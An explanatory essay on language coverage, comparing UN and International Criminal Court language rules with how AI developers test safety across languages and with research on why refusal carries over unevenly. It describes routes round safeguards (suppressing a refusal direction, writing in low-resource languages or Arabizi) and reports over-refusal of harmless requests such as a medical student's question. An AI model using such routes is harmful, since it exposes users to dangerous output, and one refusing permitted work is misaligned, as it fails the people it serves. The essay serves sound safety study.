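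In Laos, a World Food Programme survey of 35 districts found that women in 32 of them did not speak or read Lao, the national language. A notice about food or safety could therefore have been useless to many of these women, even after the agency translated it from English into Lao. The agency added pictures and captions in local languages, and sent people to explain the information aloud.

After two cyclones hit Mozambique in 2019, the same agency set up a phone line for complaints and feedback about aid. It hired 12 operators who between them spoke all the local languages of the affected areas. Many callers could not read, so written translation would not have been enough.

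The World Health Organization similarly learned from the Ebola outbreak in West Africa that people cannot help stop a disease from spreading if they don't understand how to protect themselves. Between 2016 and 2019, its emergencies programme translated almost 250 documents into more than 30 local and national languages. It chose the languages by asking what affected communities spoke, so official UN status mattered much less than it would have at UN headquarters.

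#### Complaints to the human rights committees

The UN's human rights treaty bodies are committees of independent experts that monitor whether states comply with the main human rights treaties. Most can consider a complaint from an individual if the state has accepted the procedure. The victim usually has to try the national courts first, so the committee may be the last resort.

A human rights complaint to the UN has to be in a language that the UN accepts. The UN human rights office has at times listed all six official languages in its guidance, but its petitions staff have mainly worked in English, French, Russian and Spanish. A victim who writes in Arabic or Chinese may therefore have more difficulty than the equal status of the official languages suggests.

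Someone who writes in Swahili or Tigrinya normally has to supply a translation before the committee will register the case. The UN does not provide legal aid to pay for it. Supporting documents, such as court judgments, may need translating too. Victims who can find a lawyer or charity to submit the complaint on their behalf can often avoid the problem.

Translation delays can harm people who complain to the UN. The treaty against racial discrimination gives people six months to complain after they have exhausted national remedies, and the complaints procedure for economic, social and cultural rights generally gives them a year. An asylum seeker facing deportation may have only days. In urgent cases a committee can ask the state to wait while it considers the complaint, but that is of little use if the asylum seeker is deported before someone has translated their request.

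It is hard to know how often this happens, because people who give up before registration don't appear in the statistics on registered cases, and many of them will have had other problems besides language. Some losses of protection also have causes other than language. If a committee cancels a session for lack of money, a complaint in English is delayed as long as one in Russian.

The rule could be more generous. The European Court of Human Rights works in English and French but accepts an initial application in any official language of its member states. Applicants need translations only at later stages, and only in some cases.

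The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives people on trial the right to a free interpreter if they don't understand the language of the court. If a state breaks this rule and convicts someone who could not follow the trial, that person can complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee, but only in a language the UN accepts, and nobody has to provide a free translator.

### The accused at the International Criminal Court

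The International Criminal Court, which is independent of the UN, tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Article 50 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the Court, names the same six official languages as the UN and makes English and French the working languages. The Court publishes its judgments in all six, and a party may ask to use another language if there is a good enough reason.

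Article 67, by contrast, entitles the accused to hear the charges in a language that he or she "fully understands and speaks". If the proceedings or documents are in another language, the accused gets a competent interpreter and whatever translations fairness requires, free of charge. The language need not be official anywhere. An accused person who fully understands only Lingala has a right to Lingala, and a Russian speaker gets no advantage from Russian being listed in article 50.

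Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, asked the International Criminal Court for interpretation into Lingala. The Pre-Trial Chamber refused because it thought his French was good enough. In May 2008 the Appeals Chamber reversed the decision. The judges held that requiring the accused to "fully" understand the language sets a high standard, and that the Court should generally grant such a request unless the accused is abusing the right. Under a looser test, Katanga might have had to defend himself in a language he could hold a conversation in but not follow closely in court.

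This protection is strong but covers few people. A villager who survived an attack and wants to read the judgment in Lingala has no similar right under article 67, and article 50 does not require the Court to publish it in that language. The Court can offer defendants this protection partly because it tries very few of them, so it can ask each one which language he or she understands and then find an interpreter.

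## What it means for an AI model's safety work to cover a language

A chatbot usually replies in whatever language the user writes in. Its developer can't ask each user which language they fully understand and then find an interpreter, so it has to decide in advance which languages to include in its safety work. It can choose different languages for training, testing, filters and human review. A company that says its safety work covers Hindi may have included Hindi in all four, or may only have translated one test.

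### Six layers

The table separates six things that can be true of a language and gives the information on each from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model made by the American company Anthropic. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and reports its test results.

| Layer | Meaning | Published for Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model can read and write the language | Average scores on knowledge exams, one in 42 languages and one in 11 |
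| Listing | The developer names the language as supported | A general statement that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language |
| Refusal training | The language was part of training to decline harmful requests | Languages not stated |
| Safety evaluation | The developer tested safety in the language | Seven languages for single requests; languages not stated for longer conversations |
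| Safety classifiers | The developer checked that its filters work in the language | Results by type of harm; languages not stated |
| Human review | People who read the language examine the model's failures | Experts read transcripts; languages not stated |

A language can be usable and listed while lacking the other four layers, which together make up coverage.

Where the table has "not stated", Anthropic may have done the work without describing it. A model may also refuse a dangerous request in a language the safety work didn't cover, such as Yoruba, because of what it learned in English, but nobody has measured that protection.

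A list of supported languages does little to establish whether a model's safety work covers a language. A short list, like the English-only one for a model in the joint government test, may serve as a disclaimer, but someone who writes in an unlisted language still gets an answer and has probably never seen the list.

### Usable in Yoruba, tested in Hindi

Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0 per cent on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam available in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, which Anthropic describes as low-resource. The model also averaged 93.0 per cent on an exam in English and ten Indian languages.

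Anthropic tested the safety of the model's answers to single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The tests left out Yoruba, Igbo, Chichewa and nine of the ten Indian languages, among them Bengali and Tamil.

Yoruba is therefore a close match to an official but non-working language at the UN. The developer publicly lists it among the languages in which it tests the model's abilities, but not among the languages it names for its safety tests. The match is imperfect because official status gave a Russian speaker in 1947 a written right to interpretation, while the inclusion of Yoruba in an ability test gives its speakers no rights.

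Even the exam result is weaker evidence about Yoruba than it looks, because it is an average over 42 languages. Three of those languages could score no better than guessing and the average could still be 94.0 per cent if the rest were nearly perfect, although this is very unlikely.

### Why these seven languages

Five of the UN's six official languages are among the seven in Anthropic's safety tests. The missing one is Spanish.

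Anthropic added languages other than English to its standard single-request tests in November 2025, with the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It chose Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian to balance wide use with linguistic variety, including different scripts, text directions and sentence structures. By February 2026 it had added Hindi because it is the most spoken Indian language.

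These criteria may explain why Korean is on the list and Spanish isn't. Spanish has far more speakers, but it would add little variety because it shares an alphabet and text direction with English and French, and its grammar is close to that of French.

At the UN, this would be a poor reason to leave out a language. Interpretation into French does not help a Mexican delegate who knows only Spanish. A safety test in French, however, gives some evidence about safety in Spanish, especially if the model handles the two languages in similar ways. The seven languages make more sense as a sample of the world's languages than as a list of languages whose speakers Anthropic wants to protect. It is much more doubtful that they are a good sample for Yoruba or Swahili, since all seven have large amounts of digital text.

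### One score for seven languages

Anthropic's single-request test covers 16 subject areas, and the score is the share of replies that didn't help with the harm. Anthropic reports one score for the model without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts). Other companies can build the model into their products in this form. Anthropic reports a second score for its own app, claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

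Claude Fable 5.1's average score across all seven languages was 94.67 per cent without a system prompt and 99.53 per cent in claude.ai.

If each of the seven languages has the same number of prompts, an average of 94.67 per cent means that one language could score as low as 62.7 per cent. The average is 5.33 points short of perfect, which makes 37.3 points over seven languages, and one language would account for all of them if the other six were perfect. The 62.7 per cent is a lower bound, not an estimate.

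The assumption of equal numbers is reasonable. In 2025 Anthropic used the same prompts, translated, in every language. The figures it published for four models in February 2026 also fit the assumption, since each model's overall score equals the simple average of its seven language scores. Anthropic may have changed the mix since then.

The same calculation gives a bound for two subjects that matter for user protection:

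| Requests | Version | Average over seven languages | Lowest possible score in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | No system prompt | 94.67% | 62.7% |
| All harmful requests | claude.ai | 99.53% | 96.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | No system prompt | 99.30% | 95.1% |
| Suicide and self-harm | claude.ai | 100% | 100% |
| Disordered eating | No system prompt | 95.69% | 69.8% |
| Disordered eating | claude.ai | 99.43% | 96.0% |

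Even though the claude.ai score is an average, an Arabic speaker using Anthropic's own app can't be far worse off than an English speaker on this test, whatever each language's score. Protection is less certain for people who use Claude through another company's product, such as a local health service, because it depends partly on the instructions that company writes. Anthropic encourages these companies to add safeguards like its own, and it runs further safeguards on the deployed model that the scores don't reflect.

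For languages outside the seven, the average sets no lower limit at all. The score in Spanish or Swahili could be anything.

#### When an average did conceal a weak language

A high average score can hide large differences between languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) takes another team's tests of early chatbots in ten languages and adds a column for each model's worst language. ChatGPT had the best average, at 85.6 per cent, but it scored 99.0 in English and 62.6 in Bengali, its lowest score. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2, but its lowest score was 70.1, so a buyer who cared most about the least protected users would have picked it over ChatGPT.

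The most extreme case was Vicuna, an open model from 2023, which averaged 69.3 per cent but scored 18.4 in Bengali. These models are long out of date, so their scores are no guide to current systems, but a high average can still include a very low score in one language.

#### Is one language likely to be that weak?

For Claude Fable 5.1, it probably isn't. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.34 per cent without a system prompt, and Anthropic traces most of the drop since then to requests about illegal drugs. In one test the model declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use.

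A habit like this could easily appear in several languages at once, and the missing points would then be spread among them. It could also be stronger in some languages than in others, but the pooled score doesn't show which ones.

Better evidence comes from a time when Anthropic still published the languages separately. These are the results that Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

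| | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Korean | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 99.11% | 99.87% | 99.64% | 99.72% | 99.72% | 99.61% | 99.78% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.37% | 1.09% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 0.82% | 0.35% | 1.06% |

English had the lowest safety score of the seven languages. Unsafe answers were nearly seven times as common in English as in Arabic, although they were rare in both. But the model refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic as in English. It may have been more cautious in Arabic, which would explain both results. Anthropic did not report margins of error for the individual languages, so the smaller differences may be noise.

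In the same set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers about twice as often in Korean as in English, so English isn't always the worst. The least safe language can change from one model to the next, which makes old test results a poor substitute for new ones.

By May 2026, Anthropic had dropped the separate figures from this part of the cards. It reorganised its presentation for Claude Opus 4.8 and gave only pooled results for harmful requests. It did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September.

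The timing is unfortunate because Anthropic had just replaced the AI model that marks the answers. The old model tended to give very high or very low marks, while the new one catches moderate violations that might previously have passed. February's almost equal results came from the old model, so languages that looked the same then could look different under the new one. The three later cards don't include the comparison. Publishing it would presumably take little extra work, since Anthropic needs the answers in each language to calculate the average.

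### Harder tests in fewer languages

Two languages can both count as tested even if one has had much more demanding tests. By early 2026, Anthropic's models scored so close to perfect on the standard test of 6,000 handwritten prompts that the results were no longer very informative. Anthropic therefore generated 140,000 harder prompts, but ran them only in English.

Harder harmless requests, which came with long explanations, exposed a fault that the standard test had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04 per cent of the standard harmless requests in English, but 8.5 per cent of the harder ones. In one example, a medical student describes a hospital placement at length and then asks about common symptoms of chemical exposure. The model treated the detail as a reason for suspicion and declined.

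The same model refused 0.08 per cent of harmless requests on the standard test in Korean. Korean medical students may have had the same trouble as English-speaking ones, but this result would not have shown it.

The difference did not last. Anthropic had dropped the harder set by May because newer models did almost perfectly on that as well.

#### Longer conversations

Anthropic tests longer conversations in which another AI model plays a user with a personality, a goal and a set of tactics. The description of these tests for Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't specify a language. In the results on child safety and self-harm, Anthropic notes that the single-request scores include all tested languages, but doesn't say this about the conversation scores. This is weak evidence that the conversations were in English.

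The missing information matters because these tests leave much more room for failure. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 99.3 per cent of single requests about suicide and self-harm safely, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent of conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. In claude.ai the figure for conversations was 94 per cent. The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, because one poor reply can fail a whole conversation. But scores can differ much more between languages when the overall score is 60 per cent than when it is close to 100.

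Someone in a mental health crisis is also more likely to have a conversation than to send one message. A Hindi speaker in that position can take some comfort from the single-request results, but the conversation results may not apply to Hindi at all. A model writes the user's side of these conversations, so testing in Hindi would not require a translator for that side, but someone who reads Hindi would have to check that the conversations were realistic.

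#### Filters and reviewers

The situation is similar for safety classifiers. Anthropic reports that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 caught all the harmful examples in a test on cyberattacks. It sorts the results by type of attack, and a reader can't tell whether any of the examples were in Arabic or Korean.

Human reviewers find faults that scores don't capture. Anthropic's experts noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even while it discouraged the behavior and recommended getting help. They considered the acknowledgment undesirable in any context, and the company changed the instructions in claude.ai before launch.

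A fault like that depends on a few words, and a reviewer who doesn't read Korean would have to rely on a translation, which might soften the phrase or make it sound worse. Human review may therefore be the hardest layer to extend to more languages, although Anthropic doesn't specify which languages its reviewers read.

### What translated tests leave out

Using the same prompts in every language makes the scores comparable. If the Arabic prompts differed from the English ones, a lower score in Arabic might only mean that the Arabic prompts were harder.

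The disadvantage of a translated test is that it covers only the dangers its writers had in mind. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western ways. Someone writing a test of hateful language in English could easily miss this insult, and even a perfect translation of the test would not add it.

Safety instructions can have the same limitation. The system prompt in claude.ai directs users with signs of an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation. That referral is much less useful to someone in Egypt than to someone in the United States. The model may well suggest a local service instead, but a test that rewards any referral to a helpline would not check whether the user could use the helpline.

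People also write their languages in ways that safety tests leave out. Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which spells Arabic with Latin letters. Yong and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that were safe in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers when the Arabic was written in Arabizi. Others have found similar weaknesses when users mix two languages in one sentence, as many bilingual people do every day. A list of tested languages that includes Arabic may therefore cover only the more formal ways of writing it.

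### Is safety work mainly in English?

Six of the seven languages in Anthropic's standard tests are languages other than English, so the claim that safety work happens mainly in English needs evidence. That evidence is strong for published research.

Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose summaries contained the word "safe" or "safety". All came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They read the papers, discarded the 28 per cent unrelated to AI safety, and recorded the languages in the rest.

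English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. Papers on English alone outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Part of the growth in that gap reflects a larger field, since research on other languages grew too. But English led every year and in every subject, and some of the widest gaps were in research on training models to be safe and on how people get around their safeguards.

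Languages other than English also tended to get shallower treatment. Researchers often studied English alone, while Chinese, Arabic and Spanish appeared mostly in comparisons of several languages. Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, which covered about 30 languages. A study that broad can give each language a score but has little space to explain it.

About half of the papers on English did not name the language they studied, while every paper on another language did. Many researchers evidently treat English as the default, and a reader could take their findings to apply to all languages even though nobody has checked whether they do.

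The survey could either understate or overstate how much English dominates safety research. The researchers chose these conferences because they expected more variety of languages there than at general AI conferences, so English may be even more dominant elsewhere. But the search would have missed a paper about hate speech in Nepali if it never used the word "safety". The survey also stops in 2024 and counts papers, which are a poor measure of what companies do internally.

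Yong and colleagues also looked at companies' published reports on 24 leading models. Twenty of the models worked in many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in more than one language. As with Anthropic's cards, some developers may have done more than they described.

Meta published red-teaming results for its Llama 3 models in eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers then adapted Llama 3 for Indonesian, which was not one of the eight. Because Meta lets others download and modify these models, developers can keep adding languages after Meta has finished testing.

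The count of companies dates from May 2025, six months before Anthropic added other languages to its standard tests, so it probably understates what developers do now.

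## How refusal learned in English carries over to other languages

A model can refuse harmful requests in a language its developer never singled out for safety work. Russian is not among the eight languages Meta lists for its Llama 3.1 models. Yet *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version complied with only 3.8 per cent of 572 harmful requests in Russian. In Yoruba, which is also missing from the list, it complied with 82.9 per cent.

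Refusal training in a few languages protects speakers of some other languages well but speakers of others hardly at all. Researchers who study the internal workings of models can explain fairly well why refusal carries over, but they disagree about why it sometimes doesn't.

### From a prompt to a refusal

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a few dozen layers, each of which changes the numbers. The numbers at any layer are the model's **activations**. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into probabilities for the next token, and writes its answer one token at a time.

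A model refuses a harmful request only if two steps succeed. First, its activations must differ from those for a harmless request, which is what researchers mean when they write that a model "recognises" harm. Second, that difference must make a refusal the most likely answer, so that the reply starts with "Sorry" rather than "Sure". If either step fails, the user gets a harmful answer, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which step failed.

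Refusal can carry over because models process the same meaning in similar ways across languages. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared the activations of four models on 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. The activations for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and opposites activated each time.

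A harmful request in Russian can produce activations close to those for its English translation. If training in English has made the model refuse when these activations occur, it will tend to refuse in Russian too. Refusal may carry over better in larger models, since Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

### The refusal direction

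Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024, for English, that a single **refusal direction** in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find the direction, researchers usually run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model and subtract one average from the other:

*r* = *H* − *N*

Here *H* is the mean activation on the harmful prompts and *N* is the mean on the harmless ones, both at the same layer and prompt position. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along *r*.

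Suppose activations had only two numbers, with *H* = (6, 3) and *N* = (2, 0). Then *r* = *H* − *N* = (4, 3), with length 5. A prompt with activations (5, 1) scores (5 × 4 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 4.6. The average harmful prompt scores 6.6 and the average harmless one 1.6, so this prompt looks somewhat more harmful than harmless. The same arithmetic applies to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has 3,584 numbers per token at each layer.

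A score that rises and falls with refusal might not cause it, so researchers also test the effect of changing the activations. Suppressing the direction makes the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more requests, including some harmless ones.

### The same direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages and tested three small models from 2024. They translated the replies back into English and had a classifier judge them. The table gives the share of harmful requests with which each model complied, in ten of the languages:

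| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

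The amount of digital text in a language doesn't fully explain how well refusal carries over. Japanese has much more text than Thai, but Llama complied two and a half times as often in Japanese. Meta's list of supported languages for Llama 3.1 includes Thai but not Japanese, which may be why.

When Wang and colleagues suppressed the direction they calculated from English prompts, the models complied much more often in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Strengthening the English direction cut Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from about 58 to 28 per cent, and to zero in most other languages. These models apparently use one refusal mechanism for all the languages, even Yoruba, where protection is weak.

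If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think the model's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in languages other than English. They measured this separation on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher is clearer. On Llama, English scored 0.50, German 0.22 and Yoruba 0.32.

By that measure, Llama separates the prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German. Wang and colleagues point out that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a tight cluster, which raises the score. Even so, the measure can't explain the difference in compliance by itself.

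### Recognised but not refused

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested the same three models in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in the middle group and 43.9 per cent in the low-resource group (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Qwen's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent, and Gemma's fell the least, from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent.

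They then calculated a direction from the ten high-resource languages and checked whether it still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the models rarely refused.

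But the scores of harmful prompts were lower in the low-resource languages. In the two-number example, suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. It refuses the average harmful prompt in English, at 6.6. If harmful prompts in Swahili average 3.4 and harmless ones 0.4, the two kinds are still easy to tell apart, but the model answers both. (Real models have no such exact cut-off.)

If a weak signal is the problem, strengthening it should bring refusals back. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier to control when the signal was strengthened, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. Refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from 9.8 to 12.7 per cent.

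Even then, the models still answered about a third of the harmful requests, for different reasons. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In two-thirds of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful, but the model answered despite the stronger signal. A weak signal therefore accounts for much of the gap in these models but not all of it, so the paper's title is too strong.

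Some of the results before the intervention also fit poorly with the idea that the models recognise harm. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4 per cent of harmful requests and 5.4 per cent of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5 per cent of harmful requests and 39.8 per cent of harmless ones, so its refusals in that language had little to do with whether the request was harmful.

Refusal rates depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues counted 66.6 per cent of Gemma's replies to harmful Yoruba requests as refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 56.6 per cent compliance that Wang and colleagues found on a test set of the same size and origin. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their AI judge's verdicts and found that it mistook answers for refusals more often than refusals for answers, so the true gap may be wider than their averages indicate.

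### Or understood less well

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that Aziz and colleagues overstated recognition by using harmless prompts that were too easy to tell from harmful ones. Ordinary harmless instructions differ from harmful requests in length and wording as well as in meaning. In one such comparison, a classifier using only prompt length achieved an AUC of 0.688.

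Balani and Panda therefore used XSTest, a set of prompts in which the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, like the question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Length alone then did little better than guessing. They trained a classifier on Qwen's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages, with these results for some of them:

| Language | AUC with ordinary harmless prompts | AUC with look-alike harmless prompts |
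|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The look-alikes made almost no difference to the classifier in English or French, but in Amharic they lowered its performance nearly to chance. Results were similar for Aya Expanse, a model designed for multilingual use.

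Bad translation could produce the same result, because a small mistake can turn "kill a program" into something sinister. Balani and Panda relied on machine translation, but they also translated the prompts back into English to estimate how much had gone wrong. Telugu did about as well as Arabic and Vietnamese on this check and still lost five to ten times as much accuracy. That counts against translation as the main cause, although a back-translation can look fine and miss the one word that matters. (The paper also describes its 200 harmful prompts as safe requests at one point. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, so this is probably a slip.)

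Another possible explanation is how models split text into tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with about one in Mandarin, and the extra tokens might weaken the harm signal by the end of the prompt. But Hindi needs as many tokens as Amharic, and accuracy fell far less in Hindi.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A model may recognize that a blunt request for a bomb in Swahili is harmful, yet confuse harmful and harmless requests that take closer reading. If so, its failures on blunt requests would come mostly from not refusing what it recognizes as harmful. With subtler requests, it would also fail to recognize the harm.

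Comprehension probably plays a part. Aziz and colleagues report that Llama scored 25.3 per cent in Yoruba on the Global MMLU exam, where guessing among the four options gives 25 per cent.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, give a bleaker picture of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected their translations and also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture. The researchers calculated a direction for each language, *s*, and measured how much of the English direction, *r*, it retained:

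retained share = (*s* · *r*) ÷ (*r* · *r*)

A share of 100 per cent would mean that switching from harmless to harmful prompts in another language moves the activations as far along the English direction as the same switch does in English. The share was below 10 per cent in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27 per cent. The literal and localised prompts gave very similar directions, so unfamiliar cultural references don't seem to be the main problem.

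A small share is compatible with a high AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But some shares were negative, such as −7.4 per cent for Amharic in Llama, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found no such reversal in Amharic. The two teams used different prompts and layers, and Oppong and colleagues compared each language with English alone instead of a pool of ten languages. It is hard to say how much of the conflict is real until someone applies both measures to the same prompts.

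### Harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B

The Indian company Sarvam AI built its Sarvam-30B model for English and the major Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They paired each of 100 harmful requests with a similar harmless one, a stricter comparison than using unrelated prompts.

The harm directions in the middle of the model were nearly the same in all six languages. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the English direction scored 0.90 against the Indian-language directions, which scored 0.95 against one another. The signal was weaker outside English, where the average harmful and harmless prompts were 22 to 25 units apart, compared with 37.4 in English.

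Kompella and Mahajan also compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. The difference was almost at a right angle to the harm direction and was largest in the final layers, so recognising harm and producing a refusal are largely separate processes in this model.

The later of the two processes seems to be shared less across languages. In Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely linked to harmful prompts. In the middle of the model, the English list shared five to seven experts with that of any given Indian language, but in the last layer it shared at most two. This could explain how a shared recognition of harm leads to uneven refusals.

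Strengthening the harm signal throughout the answer made the model refuse 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4 per cent of the harmless ones. This supports Aziz and colleagues, at least for languages a model has been trained on extensively. Balani and Panda's harder test also supports them for Hindi, where accuracy fell little, and the main dispute is about languages like Amharic.

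Kompella and Mahajan studied only this model in depth. They partially checked a second, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28 per cent of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7 per cent in English. All the studies of where refusal fails used models of about 30 billion parameters or fewer, because outside researchers need access to the activations. The leading commercial models could fail in other ways, or much less often.

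### Is English the model's internal language?

Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 90 to 95 per cent of that reasoning is in the Latin alphabet, even when the answer is in an Indian language. Many models write no reasoning, so researchers have to look for an internal language in their activations.

One tool for this is the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into words as if that layer were the last. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7 per cent English. When the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only near the end. The researchers think that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. They did not conclude that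 the model first translates everything into English.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found a similar pattern in whole sentences. When Gemma-2-27B wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in earlier layers for 71 per cent of the words. For Aya-23-35B, trained on 23 languages, the figure was 41 per cent. Nouns and verbs were more likely to pass through English than grammatical words.

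English has this role because of the training text. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, leaned towards Chinese in its middle layers even when processing English, while BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, had no clear internal language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports that models with a lot of Japanese in their training use Japanese internally for Japanese prompts.

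The evidence that language models "think in English" is weaker than the phrase implies. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations. The logit lens detected much more English than a method that compares activations with typical ones for each language, so part of the apparent dominance of English may come from the logit lens itself.

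For refusal, it may not matter much which language the model's shared hub is closest to. A direction calculated from Thai prompts controlled refusal in other languages about as well as one calculated from English prompts. Refusal works for a Yoruba speaker only if Yoruba requests reach the hub intact and the result affects the answer.

### The comparison with relay

At the UN, a speech in Arabic may reach Russian listeners by relay through English. Either interpreter can make a mistake, and the one working into Russian may be unable to notice an error in the English.

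Relay through English reduces the number of directions needed to interpret among six languages from 30 to ten, five into English and five out of it. A model saves comparable work when it reuses in Russian what it learned about refusal in English.

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of relay error inside two models. They had Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and used the logit lens to check whether the right concept had appeared in the models' intermediate layers in any other language. It had for more than 90 per cent of the correct answers. English supplied 48.5 per cent of the correct intermediate words in Llama and 30.7 per cent in Aya, and other widely used languages supplied most of the rest, so the hub was more of a mixture than a single relay language.

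When the source language was Telugu, Aya often failed to find the concept, and it did badly even when the target was French. With less-resourced target languages such as Marathi, the models often found the concept but failed to produce the word. These output failures made up more than half of all failures in 65 per cent of language pairs for Aya and 78 per cent for Llama. Developers may be able to correct them in a model's final layers, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes researchers changing a model's output language by adjusting a few features there.

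Failures of refusal only partly resemble these errors. A model that can't distinguish a harmful request in Amharic from a harmless look-alike fails at the input stage, like an interpreter who mishears a speech. Sarvam-30B's failures come later, and they aren't translation errors. The model writes good Hindi but answers requests it should decline. The nearest equivalent is an interpreter who understands a delegate's objection but leaves it out of an otherwise fluent version.

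With relay, an error in the English version of a speech also reaches every listener who depends on that version. Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence, since suppressing the English direction weakened refusal in all the languages. A flaw in English refusal training could likewise affect languages that nobody has tested.

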